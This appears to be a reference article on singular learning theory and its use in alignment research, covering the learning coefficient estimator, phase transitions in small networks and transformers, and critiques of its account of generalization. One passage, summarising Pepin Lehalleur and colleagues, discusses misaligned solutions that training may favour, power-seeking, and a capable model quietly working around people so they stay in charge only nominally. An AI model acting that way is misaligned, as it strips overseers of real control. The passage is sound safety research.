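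Large models raise a more basic difficulty, because their loss usually falls smoothly. Murfet suggested to Filan in 2024 that one part of a model may be steadily memorizing the names of American presidents while another part has stalled before an abrupt improvement. The total loss keeps falling, so the curve has no plateau. If this is right, most transitions are local to certain weights and certain kinds of data, and only rare changes that affect the whole network will be visible in the loss.

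This led the group to a more precise measurement. Researchers freeze all the weights except those in one component, such as an attention head, treat that component as a smaller model, and estimate its local learning coefficient. A sharp change in the estimate might reveal a transition that isn't visible in the total loss. This partly answers the objection that transitions are too frequent, because researchers can follow one component at a time. It also makes the original hypothesis harder to disprove, because a transition that doesn't show up in the whole network may still be found in some smaller part. Murfet said it was still unclear whether phase transitions mattered in very large models.

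Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection when she assessed the agenda for LessWrong's annual review of 2023 posts. She considered it one of the most interesting alignment agendas because it tried to understand deep learning directly and combined serious mathematics with experiments. But she was not convinced that phase transitions belonged at its center. She would have put generalization there, since people need to know when a system trained to behave well will keep doing so in new conditions. She also thought a sufficiently universal theory of generalization might help researchers infer human values from human behavior, or at least define those values precisely enough for theoretical work.

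Kosoy identified two gaps in singular learning theory. First, ideal Bayesian inference takes too much computation for any real system, so the theory had to be connected to stochastic gradient descent or another practical algorithm. She suggested looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long a sampling algorithm takes to settle, much as the learning coefficient controls how much data a learner needs. Second, the theory's main theorems apply to singular models in general, so it still had to explain what is special about neural networks. If researchers filled both gaps, she wrote, singular learning theory would become the theory for understanding deep learning. By the time of her review, the group was already moving toward the emphasis on generalization that she recommended.

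### From phase transitions to training data

In the 2024 interview with Filan, Murfet explained Soares's worry that capabilities will generalize further than alignment mainly in terms of training data. Different large networks seem to learn similar internal representations. Since they mainly have their data in common, he inferred that structure in the data largely determines structure in the networks.

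Planning and reasoning may be deep patterns in the data, as arithmetic is. The behavior that developers add afterwards, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, may be shallower and more easily lost. Murfet's version of this argument does not need Soares's comparison with human evolution, a comparison that critics often attack.

The best evidence for this account comes from deep linear networks, which tend to learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Language models are very different from these networks, so the evidence may not carry over, and a pattern that a network learns early may not survive a change of conditions. Murfet believed geometric quantities like the learning coefficient might eventually distinguish deep structures from fragile ones, but no existing quantity did.

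For this purpose, researchers need to know what happens to a network when its data change, and watching it train is only one way to find out. Timaeus had already announced structural generalization, a research direction on how a model's internal structures shape its predictions on unfamiliar kinds of input. By late 2024, Hoogland had told Filan in *38.2*, a short AXRP episode, that developmental interpretability was only one part of the work on singular learning theory and alignment. Researchers could also keep a trained network fixed, vary the data on which they evaluate it, and see how the geometry around its weights changes. A large change might indicate that the network handles the new data by a different method.

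Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general position in *You Are What You Eat*. Hoogland, Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel, three of the four people behind the 2023 agenda, were coauthors. They argued that structure in the data shapes the loss landscape, the loss landscape shapes the course of training, and the course of training shapes the model's internal structure and so its behavior in new situations. The main alignment methods, such as training on examples of good behavior or on human preferences, all work by changing the data. Developers then judge the resulting behavior without understanding the steps in between.

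The free energy formula also had a new role. In 2023 it was a reason to expect detectable transitions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues used it to argue that a model can turn out misaligned even when its training data specify the right behavior perfectly. Suppose a network has an aligned solution that is accurate but complex, and a misaligned one that is slightly less accurate but simpler. If the smaller terms cancel, a Bayesian learner prefers the misaligned solution as long as

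n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

Here n is the number of examples, Δλ is how much higher the aligned solution's learning coefficient is, and Δℓ is how much higher the misaligned solution's loss is. Suppose Δλ is 50 and the misaligned solution errs on one example in 10,000, adding one unit of loss each time. Then Δℓ is 0.0001, and the learner favors the misaligned solution until it has seen about 7.9 million examples. If the examples that expose the error were ten times as common, the learner would switch after about 670,000. A shortcut that fails only in rare cases can therefore last a long time, and developers can shorten that time by adding more of those cases to the data.

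The calculation shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is likely. It assumes that ordinary training favors the same solutions as a Bayesian learner and that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues defended the second assumption by pointing out that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rough rule that usually gives the right answer may need fewer effective parameters. But simplicity can also help, as in the experiment they cited to connect the calculation with real training, where the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one memorized the training tasks.

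They also worried about dangerous patterns that are common in real data. Money and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a model may learn to seek them whatever its developers intended. A very capable model might also learn that human decisions are worse than its own. It could then work around people without openly disobeying them, leaving them in charge in name only.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues wanted researchers to learn to both "read" and "write" models. Reading is interpretability with a firmer mathematical basis. Writing means choosing patterns in the data while reliably predicting what structures they will produce. The 2023 agenda had mentioned intervening in training, but mostly offered ways to notice changes. By 2025 the group hoped to control which changes took place. They acknowledged that this would be harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from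 the results of its own actions. The model helps create its training data, so developers can't simply choose the data in advance.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues considered the objection that developers may not need any of this theory, since trial and error has served them well so far. They replied by turning Murfet's comparison with steam engines into an argument about safety, since thermodynamics became necessary once higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, develops the comparison, with AI scaling laws in place of the early gas laws. The history is a reason to look for a theory of deep learning, but it does not show that singular learning theory is the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also took seriously the objection that neural networks are too complicated for anyone to understand in the necessary detail.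 They pointed to recent successes in interpretability, but admitted that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

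## What did the first experiments find?

To test the developmental interpretability agenda, researchers had to measure the learning coefficient of trained networks. Between August 2023 and October 2024, Murfet's group and Timaeus published a way to estimate it and used it in three main tests. These were early results on very small networks, and later work has both strengthened and complicated them.

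### Estimating the learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues released the method in August 2023, in a paper then titled *Quantifying degeneracy in singular models via the learning coefficient*. The method disturbs the trained weights at random and measures how much the loss rises on average. When degeneracy is high, many disturbances don't raise the loss, so the average rise is small.

The sampler starts at the trained weights, w*. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data and moves the weights slightly downhill, as in ordinary training. It also pulls them a little way back toward w* and adds random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. After many steps, the sampler visits each point w near w* with a probability roughly proportional to

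exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

Here L is the average loss on the n examples and γ is the strength of the pull. The number β is an inverse temperature. Setting it to 1 gives the ordinary posterior near w*, and smaller values flatten the posterior so that the weights wander further. Researchers discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and compute

λ̂ = nβ·(average of L(w) − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

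With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.001 higher than the loss of the trained weights, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) is about 72.

The formula is easiest to understand with a single weight. If the excess loss is w², the flattened posterior is a bell curve, and the average of nβw² is exactly 1/2. Replacing w² with 100w² leaves the average at 1/2, because the steeper loss keeps the weight closer to zero. If the excess loss is w⁴, the average is 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes zero. These values equal each kind of weight's contribution to λ.

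Watanabe had shown in 2013 that at this temperature the average total loss matches the free energy in its two leading terms. Lau and colleagues adapted his result to the neighborhood of a single solution. They replaced a hard boundary around w* with the gentler pull and conjectured, but did not prove, that the coefficient stays the same for a suitable γ.

### Checks against known values

Lau and colleagues first applied the estimator to a network with two neurons and to a much larger one that classified handwritten digits. Furman and Lau (2024) then studied larger networks in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. A revised version of Lau and colleagues' paper compares estimates with exact values for more than 500 randomly built deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently worked out the true coefficients for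 this family. The estimates followed them closely across the whole range, including when Lau and colleagues found the solution by training.

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models with known coefficients, but they can compute only linear functions. The coefficients of ordinary networks aren't known, so Lau and colleagues could only check whether the estimates changed in sensible ways. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) all lowered the estimates and improved accuracy on new images. The training loss was close to zero in most of these runs, so it couldn't have been used to tell them apart.

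One weakness of the estimator is that its results depend on its settings, especially the step size. If the step size is too small, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation breaks down. Larger networks need smaller steps and therefore more of them, so researchers must tune the settings again for each size. Much of the advice on tuning comes from deep linear networks, where the correct value is known.

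The sampler may also find weights with a lower loss than the starting point, which can make the estimate negative. A stronger pull toward the starting point prevents this, but it also hides part of the loss's geometry. In a direction where the loss and the pull are equally strong, the contribution to the estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the pull is nine times as strong, it falls to 1/20. Directions that the loss constrains only weakly therefore add almost nothing to the estimate.

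Other samplers may reduce some of these problems. *From Global to Local*, a 2025 benchmark, tested several on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters and reported the best results for samplers that adjust the step size separately for each weight.

### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested Watanabe's theory on the small network that had been the main subject of the June summit. Their version has six features and two hidden values, so each feature is again an arrow in a plane. Only one feature is active at a time. In several arrangements where the slope of the loss is zero, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

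The network has 18 parameters, two for each arrow and one constant for each output. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that can. In a hexagon all 17 do, so λ is half of 17, or 8.5. In a pentagon, the sixth arrow and its constant can also move without affecting the loss, which removes three more directions and makes λ 7. The hexagon is more accurate, with a loss of 0.048 against the pentagon's 0.069.

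A Bayesian learner should therefore prefer the pentagon when it has little data and the hexagon when it has more. Chen and colleagues predicted from the free energy formula that the change would come at about 600 examples. They then drew ten datasets at each sample size, sampled from the posterior and sorted the samples by shape. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

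This was a strong test of the theory because Chen and colleagues had calculated both values of λ by hand, without using the estimator. It also answered a doubt about whether a formula derived for unlimited data could work with a few hundred examples, at least for this network. With fewer than about 400 examples, the researchers could no longer sort the shapes reliably, so they didn't count any agreement there as evidence.

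Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In one set of runs they started near a square arrangement, so that training would pass through several poor solutions. In another set they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior given 100 examples. In both sets, the loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly and then flattened again. The plateaus matched the polygons and their variants, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss fell. At the most degenerate squares the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient, so they relied only on the order of the estimates.

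Chen and colleagues had confirmed the transition from a pentagon to a hexagon for a Bayesian learner, but they never saw SGD make it. A posterior can shift its weight between distant regions of parameter space, while SGD has to travel from one to the other and may meet a barrier. The researchers thought the transition might still happen in training, but with a low probability at each step.

Murfet's idea that sudden changes in training have Bayesian transitions behind them is called the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis* in the paper. The calculations supported it for all but two of the changes that Chen and colleagues saw, and were inconclusive for those two. The missing hexagons don't contradict the hypothesis, because it doesn't require every Bayesian transition to occur in training. This also means that knowing all of a network's Bayesian transitions isn't enough to predict which ones will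 occur during training.

### Modular addition

At the Melbourne hackathon in October 2023, a small team tried the estimator on networks that add two numbers modulo p, as on a clock with p hours. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, expected λ to grow in proportion to p if a network had learned the rule, and roughly with p² if it had memorized the answers. For networks that had learned the rule, the estimates grew almost exactly linearly with p, although they were up to about twice the predicted size. For networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, the estimates grew quadratically up to about p = 25, after which the fit got worse.

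Panickssery and Vaintrob suggested afterwards that the sampled solutions had at least two working circuits instead of one, which would explain the doubling. They concluded that similar methods should distinguish different kinds of generalization in industry-scale networks. That was a bold conclusion to draw from a very symmetric task with only p² possible inputs, and they listed both the symmetry and the small number of inputs as limitations.

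### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to two kinds of transformer. One was a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of attention heads, similar to models in which Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression. Given a list of noisy examples of a hidden linear rule, it had to predict the next value. The rule changed from list to list, so the model had to infer it from the examples each time.

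The researchers could not use the theory to predict which stages would occur or when. They reasoned by analogy with Bayesian transitions that each important change would appear as a rise or fall in the LLC, with a brief plateau before and after it. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary at each plateau, which divided each training run into five stages. Then they looked for changes in the model during each stage.

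| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the preceding token begin to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model starts to learn from context |
| Language | after 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
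| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in a late layer fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | after 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

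Several of these changes are hard to see in the loss, which mostly falls smoothly. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated training from different random starting points. In the regression model, measures based on the curvature of the loss did not show the same clear boundaries. These results support the agenda's claim that researchers can use the LLC to decide when to look inside a network, even if they don't know beforehand what will form.

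The match between stages and changes is weaker evidence than the table may suggest. Hoogland and colleagues chose many of their measurements for the particular model and looked for changes after drawing the stage boundaries. A network changes in many ways during training, so a long enough search will probably find a change in any interval. The match is most convincing for the induction heads, because earlier researchers had already described them and shown how to detect them. Even there, the heads involved began to work together during the second stage, before the model's attention patterns or predictions showed any sign of the finished mechanism.

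The LLC also fell in three of the stages, whereas a typical Bayesian transition would raise it. It fell in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and in the regression model between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues pointed out that a fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but acknowledged that no existing theory fully explained these stages.

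For the regression model, the researchers suggested that when weights in the last layers fell to zero, many other weights stopped affecting the output. They had no such explanation for the language model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops the idea of falling complexity by treating grokking as a move from a solution with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC. This makes falls in the LLC less surprising, but it doesn't explain what happened in the language model.

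### From "validates" to "suggestive evidence"

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the LessWrong post that accompanied the results, says that finding stages in more realistic models "validates a major prediction of SLT" and that its authors now expect the agenda to work. But Hoogland and colleagues followed individual training runs and did not measure a posterior shifting between solutions, which Chen and colleagues had done for the toy model. The results therefore don't prove that the stages are phase transitions in the theory's sense.

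The post admits a further problem, which it calls "a slight sleight of hand". The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, but the language model's gradients never came close to zero during training. The post's working hypothesis is that the model might be at a minimum for some part of its data. It has no theory to support this, and justifies the measurements mainly because the plateaus coincided with changes observed in other ways.

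The post describes another way to find stages. The researchers recorded the model's outputs throughout training, reduced them to a few dimensions and looked for sharp turns in the resulting path. Random motion can produce similar turns, so they counted only those that appeared at the same time in several views of the path. The methods section of the 2025 revision uses only the LLC to divide training into stages.

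The paper's claims became more careful. The 2025 revision had "Drives" in its title, although its discussion left open whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model, a question for future work. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaced "Drives" with "and". Its abstract describes the result as "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked in transformers. This wording fits the experiments better, since they show degeneracy and development changing together in a few small models.

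Some writers still use the stronger term "phase transition." *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that the estimated LLC jumps at certain moments in training and uses the term for these jumps. Readers who know Watanabe's definition could take this to mean that researchers have found his kind of transition in large networks.

### Following single attention heads

An LLC for a whole model can show that something changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) returned to the two-layer language model and measured the LLC of each attention head separately, with all the other weights frozen. They could also measure the loss on different data, for example on computer code instead of general text.

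The researchers had no firm expectation of how the coefficients would relate to what each head did. When they plotted the estimates throughout training, the curves fell into groups, and a standard clustering program recovered nearly the same groups they had found by studying the heads' behavior. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as induction, ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorized many common phrases ended with high ones. This is consistent with the idea that λ measures how much information a component stores.

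Other results were closer to real predictions. Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on general text, because code contains a lot of repetition, such as recurring variable names. They expected heads that had memorized phrases uncommon in code to have lower coefficients on code. Both expectations were correct.

The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. This suggested something new about the network, that this head had specialized in patterns typical of code. Wang and colleagues tested this by disabling each head in turn and looking at which predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher LLC, these involved more punctuation and special characters, which confirmed the specialization.

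The measurements also led Wang and colleagues to a mechanism that nobody had described before. They measured the heads' coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, which could predict only simple phrases. Partway through training, the coefficients of some first-layer heads fell sharply. They suspected that these heads were shifting from predicting simple phrases to passing information to second-layer heads, so that the two layers together could handle more complex patterns.

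They tested this on a second-layer head that helps match brackets. When they blocked the information it received from the first-layer heads, the model got worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the time they had predicted. For brackets that were not nested, the blocking had little effect by the end of training. This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it does not depend on the LLC being exactly right.

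Nobody knows the true coefficients for a transformer, so Wang and colleagues could not check their estimates, and they trusted the order of the estimates more than their size. They also found that they could not confidently group the heads from a single measurement at the end of training and needed the whole curve. This supports the developmental approach, but measuring the curve requires checkpoints saved throughout training.

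### Compression as a check on larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for another way to check LLC estimates in models whose true coefficients are unknown. A network that stores its solution in few effective parameters should be easy to compress, so they measured how far they could compress a model before its loss rose by a fixed amount, and compared the result with its estimated LLC.

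They justified the comparison with a theorem about sending data as a two-part message. The sender first describes a model, then sends the data in a code based on that model. A more precise description of the model is longer but shortens the rest of the message. If the model can express the true distribution, some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by λ log n plus smaller terms. λ log n is also the complexity term in Watanabe's free energy formula.

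Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. As they expected, models with higher LLCs were generally harder to compress. The relationship was closest for quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Over much of training, the estimated LLC and the number of bits had a nearly linear relationship.

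This is useful support for the estimator at a scale more than a thousand times that of the 2024 language model. But quantization shifts each weight slightly, and the estimator also shifts the weights and records how much the loss rises, so some agreement between the two measurements is likely even if the estimator does not recover the true λ. The work was also not an outside test, because it came from Timaeus and from Lau, who was by then at the UK AI Security Institute.

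### Independent tests

In late 2025, Anish Lakkapragada at Yale ran a group of small tests with mixed results, reported in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. The first tested whether the change in free energy at a transition is related to how long the transition takes. This idea came from the chemistry of reaction rates and is not part of Watanabe's theory. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, only 168 grokked. Lakkapragada judged their timing consistent with the idea, but the fit was weak.

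The same test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive. The direction of the relationship depended on the rule for deciding when a transition had occurred. This is a practical problem for developmental interpretability, since two reasonable definitions of a transition can lead to opposite conclusions even in a tiny network known for its sudden changes.

Lakkapragada also compared estimated coefficients with known ones. For linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a narrower layer of r neurons, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², ignoring any constant term. It had the right shape, but the multipliers of r and r² were about 13% and 14% too low, respectively.

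For polynomials, the estimates fell well below the theoretical value of about half the degree. A likely cause is that high powers of small numbers are close to zero, so many of the coefficients hardly affect the loss and add little to the estimate. The largest polynomials also had about 1,000 coefficients and only 500 training examples, which cannot determine them all. Lakkapragada's explanation was that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular, but this can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients.

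### The largest models so far

By late 2026, researchers had applied the LLC and related methods to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). The computation required had therefore not confined the method to toy networks, a limit critics could reasonably have feared in 2023. It was less clear how to interpret the results at that scale.

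Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that with standard settings the sampler moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. The resulting estimate no longer describes the close neighborhood of the trained weights, as the LLC is supposed to. When they made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, it overwhelmed the loss and determined the samples almost entirely. Lau and colleagues had warned about both problems in 2023 but suggested that careful tuning could avoid them.

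Ji and colleagues also asked whether the geometry of the loss agrees with what mechanistic interpretability finds in a large model. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, learns to close nested brackets. They first identified the components responsible by changing their outputs and observing the effect on the model's predictions. They then compared these effects with the geometry around all 144 attention heads and other components at 154 points in training, keeping the sampler within a region where the predictions stayed the same.

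From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's importance for the task correlated with changes in the total curvature of the loss around it, with a typical correlation of 0.51. This was an ordinary measure of curvature rather than the LLC, and much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

A measure closer to the LLC, which counts how many directions the data constrain, gave more information about individual components. It tracked changes in importance across the components as a group, but once a component had become part of the bracket-matching circuit, the measure did not track its further growth.

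## Does the theory explain why neural networks generalize?

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, so that the labels had no relation to the images. Popular neural networks still fit the training labels almost perfectly. With the true labels, the same networks fit the training images and also classified new images well. An explanation of generalization has to account for both results.

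*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this was a problem for classical learning theory, which attributes good generalization to a limited choice of functions. A learner with few functions to choose from is unlikely to match its training data by luck, so a close match suggests that it has found a real pattern. A large network can compute far too many functions for this argument to work. The networks also fit random labels, which should have been impossible if training could reach only a few of those functions. When Zhang and colleagues switched off three common techniques for discouraging complicated solutions, the networks did only slightly worse on new images. A 2026 forum post about the experiment is titled *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, which its author admits is an exaggeration.

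Carroll cited the experiment in his post on Occam's razor, and some readers concluded that the learning coefficient explained why neural networks generalize. In 2023, Ege Erdil asked whether this explanation needed any algebraic geometry, and Joar Skalse denied that it explained generalization at all.

### What does the geometry add?

The day before the June summit opened, Erdil (2023), in *My impression of singular learning theory*, restated the theory without any geometry, by counting parameter settings. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so a network has a finite number of settings, and each one computes some function. Suppose that training ends at a given setting with a probability proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss and β depends on the learning rate. The probability of ending with a function f is then proportional to

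(number of settings that compute f) × exp(−βL(f))

If two functions have the same loss but a thousand times as many parameter settings compute the first, training is a thousand times as likely to find it. Erdil expected training to favor simple functions, because a flexible network needs only a few of its bits to compute one and the remaining bits can take any value. Learning would then resemble Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian inference that considers every computer program and favors short ones.

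The first commenter liked this presentation but thought the counting would be harder in practice, because the number of settings depends on how the computer rounds its numbers. The commenter added that the volume definition of λ requires only calculus, and that Hironaka's theorem is needed only to calculate it. Erdil replied that engineers had kept lowering the precision of their networks' weights, and that if generalization depended on properties that only continuous weights have, the networks should have generalized worse as precision fell.

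Another commenter thought that the idea of a built-in preference for simple functions went back to the 1990s, and that Watanabe's real addition was that the most singular points come to dominate as the data grow. A third offered the example f(x) = θ1θ2x, where the correct output is always zero. The best settings form the cross described earlier. They all compute the same function, so Erdil's formula gives none of them an advantage, but Watanabe's theory favors the center.

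Erdil answered that a careful count would also favor the center, because more of the settings around it are nearly perfect, and after rounding these compute the zero function too. But he didn't see why the learner's choice of setting should matter to anyone interested in generalization if all the settings compute the same function. The commenter suggested that it matters when training stops early. If both weights are still 0.01 too high, a learner heading for (0, 1) ends with a slope of 0.0101, and one heading for the center ends with 0.0001. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) similarly suggests that stopping early lowers a network's effective number of parameters, because many different functions reach the same loss by then.

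However, the pull toward the center is weak, because every point on the cross has λ = 1/2 and the center differs only in its multiplicity. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and there are n = 10,000 examples, a central square with sides of 0.2 contains about 18% of the settings with an excess loss below 1/n. Raising this share to 55% takes around 100 million examples.

Erdil also tried to derive a testable prediction from his version. If training amounts to one Bayesian update on all the data, the learning rate should be roughly 2Nb/D, where N is the number of parameters, b the batch size and D the amount of data. For a billion parameters, batches of a million tokens and 20 billion tokens of data, this gives a learning rate of 100,000, while engineers use rates far below 1. Erdil called the prediction "pretty bad" and concluded that his picture probably lacked something important. The failure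 is evidence against treating training as Bayesian sampling in this simple way, but Watanabe's theorems don't cover learning rates.

### Skalse's argument

Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the summit, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* on the Alignment Forum on 19 November 2023. Skalse did not dispute Watanabe's theorems, only their importance for understanding neural networks. The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

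1. To understand how a learner generalizes, one must understand its inductive bias, meaning which functions it prefers among those that fit the data.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner with parameters comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both the prior and the map.
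4. Singular learning theory therefore cannot explain generalization.

The random-label experiment supports the first premise. A network can fit its training data in many ways, most of which would do badly on new data, so its success must depend on which one training produces. Skalse compared a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, with a network of 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 handwritten digits. One would expect the polynomial to do badly on new points, but the network does well on new digits. A commenter objected that polynomials can also improve as they grow far beyond the size needed to fit the data, so the contrast is less sharp than Skalse suggested.

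In support of the second premise, Skalse pointed out that changing a network's architecture, for example from fully connected to convolutional, can greatly change how it generalizes. Changing the training algorithm usually has a smaller effect. Changing the architecture changes the parameter-function map, so the map is probably the more important factor.

The third premise was the most controversial. Watanabe's theorems hold for a wide range of priors and maps, including those of learners nobody would want to use. Skalse called the theory's result on generalization "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it shows only that a learner will do well by the standards of its own prior. To draw conclusions about real problems, one must also assume that the prior suits them.

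Watanabe proved that his formula for the error of a Bayesian learner, λ/n, holds separately for each true distribution that the model can express, rather than as an average over the prior. But λ itself depends on the true distribution, so Skalse's objection becomes the question of why λ should be low for the tasks that people care about.

### An explanation from the parameter-function map

Skalse preferred an explanation from earlier work with Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues with showing that the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes favors functions of low complexity. Complexity here usually means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. In Skalse's rough version, a random setting of the weights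 computes a given function of complexity K with probability about 2^−K. Skalse added that training by gradient descent is roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data and are not too far from zero.

A small example shows how this could solve the puzzle. Suppose the true function has a complexity of 10 bits and the learner has seen 20 yes-or-no labels. There are about a billion functions with a complexity of 30 bits. Each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels by luck, so about a thousand of them do. If the learner weighted every function equally, these thousand would outweigh the true one by a thousand to one. With weights of 2^−K, the true function has a weight of about one thousandth and the other thousand have a combined weight of about one millionth, so the true function outweighs them by about a thousand to one.

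The same preference would let the network fit random labels. No simple function matches them, so the network finds a complex one. But the explanation works only if real patterns are simple. If the true function had a complexity of 30 bits, it would be one of about a thousand equally likely candidates. Skalse acknowledged in the comments that the simplicity of real patterns is an assumption about the world that mathematics cannot establish.

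Another commenter argued that Skalse had not explained the preference for simple functions either. You can describe a function by describing the map from parameters to functions and then saying which part of the parameter space computes it. If the function fills 1/1,024 of the space, specifying that part takes only about 10 bits. So when the map is simple, any function that fills a large part of the space must also be fairly simple. This is true of any simple map, including that of an ordinary polynomial, which the commenter considered a poor learner. But the argument doesn't guarantee that simple functions fill large parts of the space. Neural networks might learn better than polynomials because more of the useful simple functions fill large parts of their parameter space, and the commenter thought that neither Skalse's account nor Watanabe's theory explained why they would.

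### A polynomial with fifteen parameters

Skalse's main example was a learner with the map

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

Skalse described a learner that sees a single example, in which an input of 1 gives an output of 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considered the constant 1 the simplest, but argued that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because the parameters around it can move in more directions without changing the function. If so, singular learning theory applies to a learner that is biased toward the more complicated function. An earlier version of the example had the parameters the other way around, with one for the constant and five for x⁴. Skalse corrected it after a reader noticed that it favored the constant.

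The corrected example doesn't work as stated either. The following calculation is this reference's own and uses Watanabe's rules for combining separate groups of parameters. Suppose first that the inputs vary enough to fix all five coefficients of the polynomial. The excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one per coefficient, and each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ. This is true even of a coefficient that should be zero, however many parameters it contains, as it was for the cross with two. So every polynomial the model can express has λ = 5/2.

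Only the multiplicity m differs. It starts at 1, nonzero coefficients add nothing to it, and each coefficient that should be zero adds p − 1, where p is the number of parameters multiplied together to form that coefficient.

| True function | Parameters in its nonzero coefficient | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 5/2 | 11 |
| x³ | 2 | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 3 | 5/2 | 9 |
| x | 4 | 5/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5/2 | 7 |

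Skalse was right that x⁴ has more freedom around it. When θ1 is 1 and all the other parameters are zero, the parameters can start to move in 14 independent directions without changing the function, compared with at most 13 for the constant. But one can't combine these directions freely, as at the center of the cross, so they raise the multiplicity m and leave λ unchanged. The higher m means this learner should learn x⁴ slightly faster than the constant. In Skalse's original version, m was 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favored the constant.

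With Skalse's single example, λ and m don't distinguish the five functions. If every input is 1, only the sum of the coefficients affects the loss. That sum always responds directly to θ1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution. Which function the learner favors depends on the bounded terms that the free energy formula leaves out, which depend on the prior and the map. The example therefore supports Skalse's second premise, but not in the way Skalse intended.

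A simpler model does establish Skalse's general point, though this calculation is again this reference's own. Let f(x) = (1 − u³)x⁴, with a single parameter u. At u = 0 the model computes x⁴, and at u = 1 it computes the zero function. If the truth is x⁴, the excess loss is proportional to u⁶ and λ = 1/6. If the truth is zero, the excess loss near u = 1 is proportional to (u − 1)² and λ = 1/2. By Watanabe's formula, this learner's error on new data is three times as large when the truth is zero, the simpler function.

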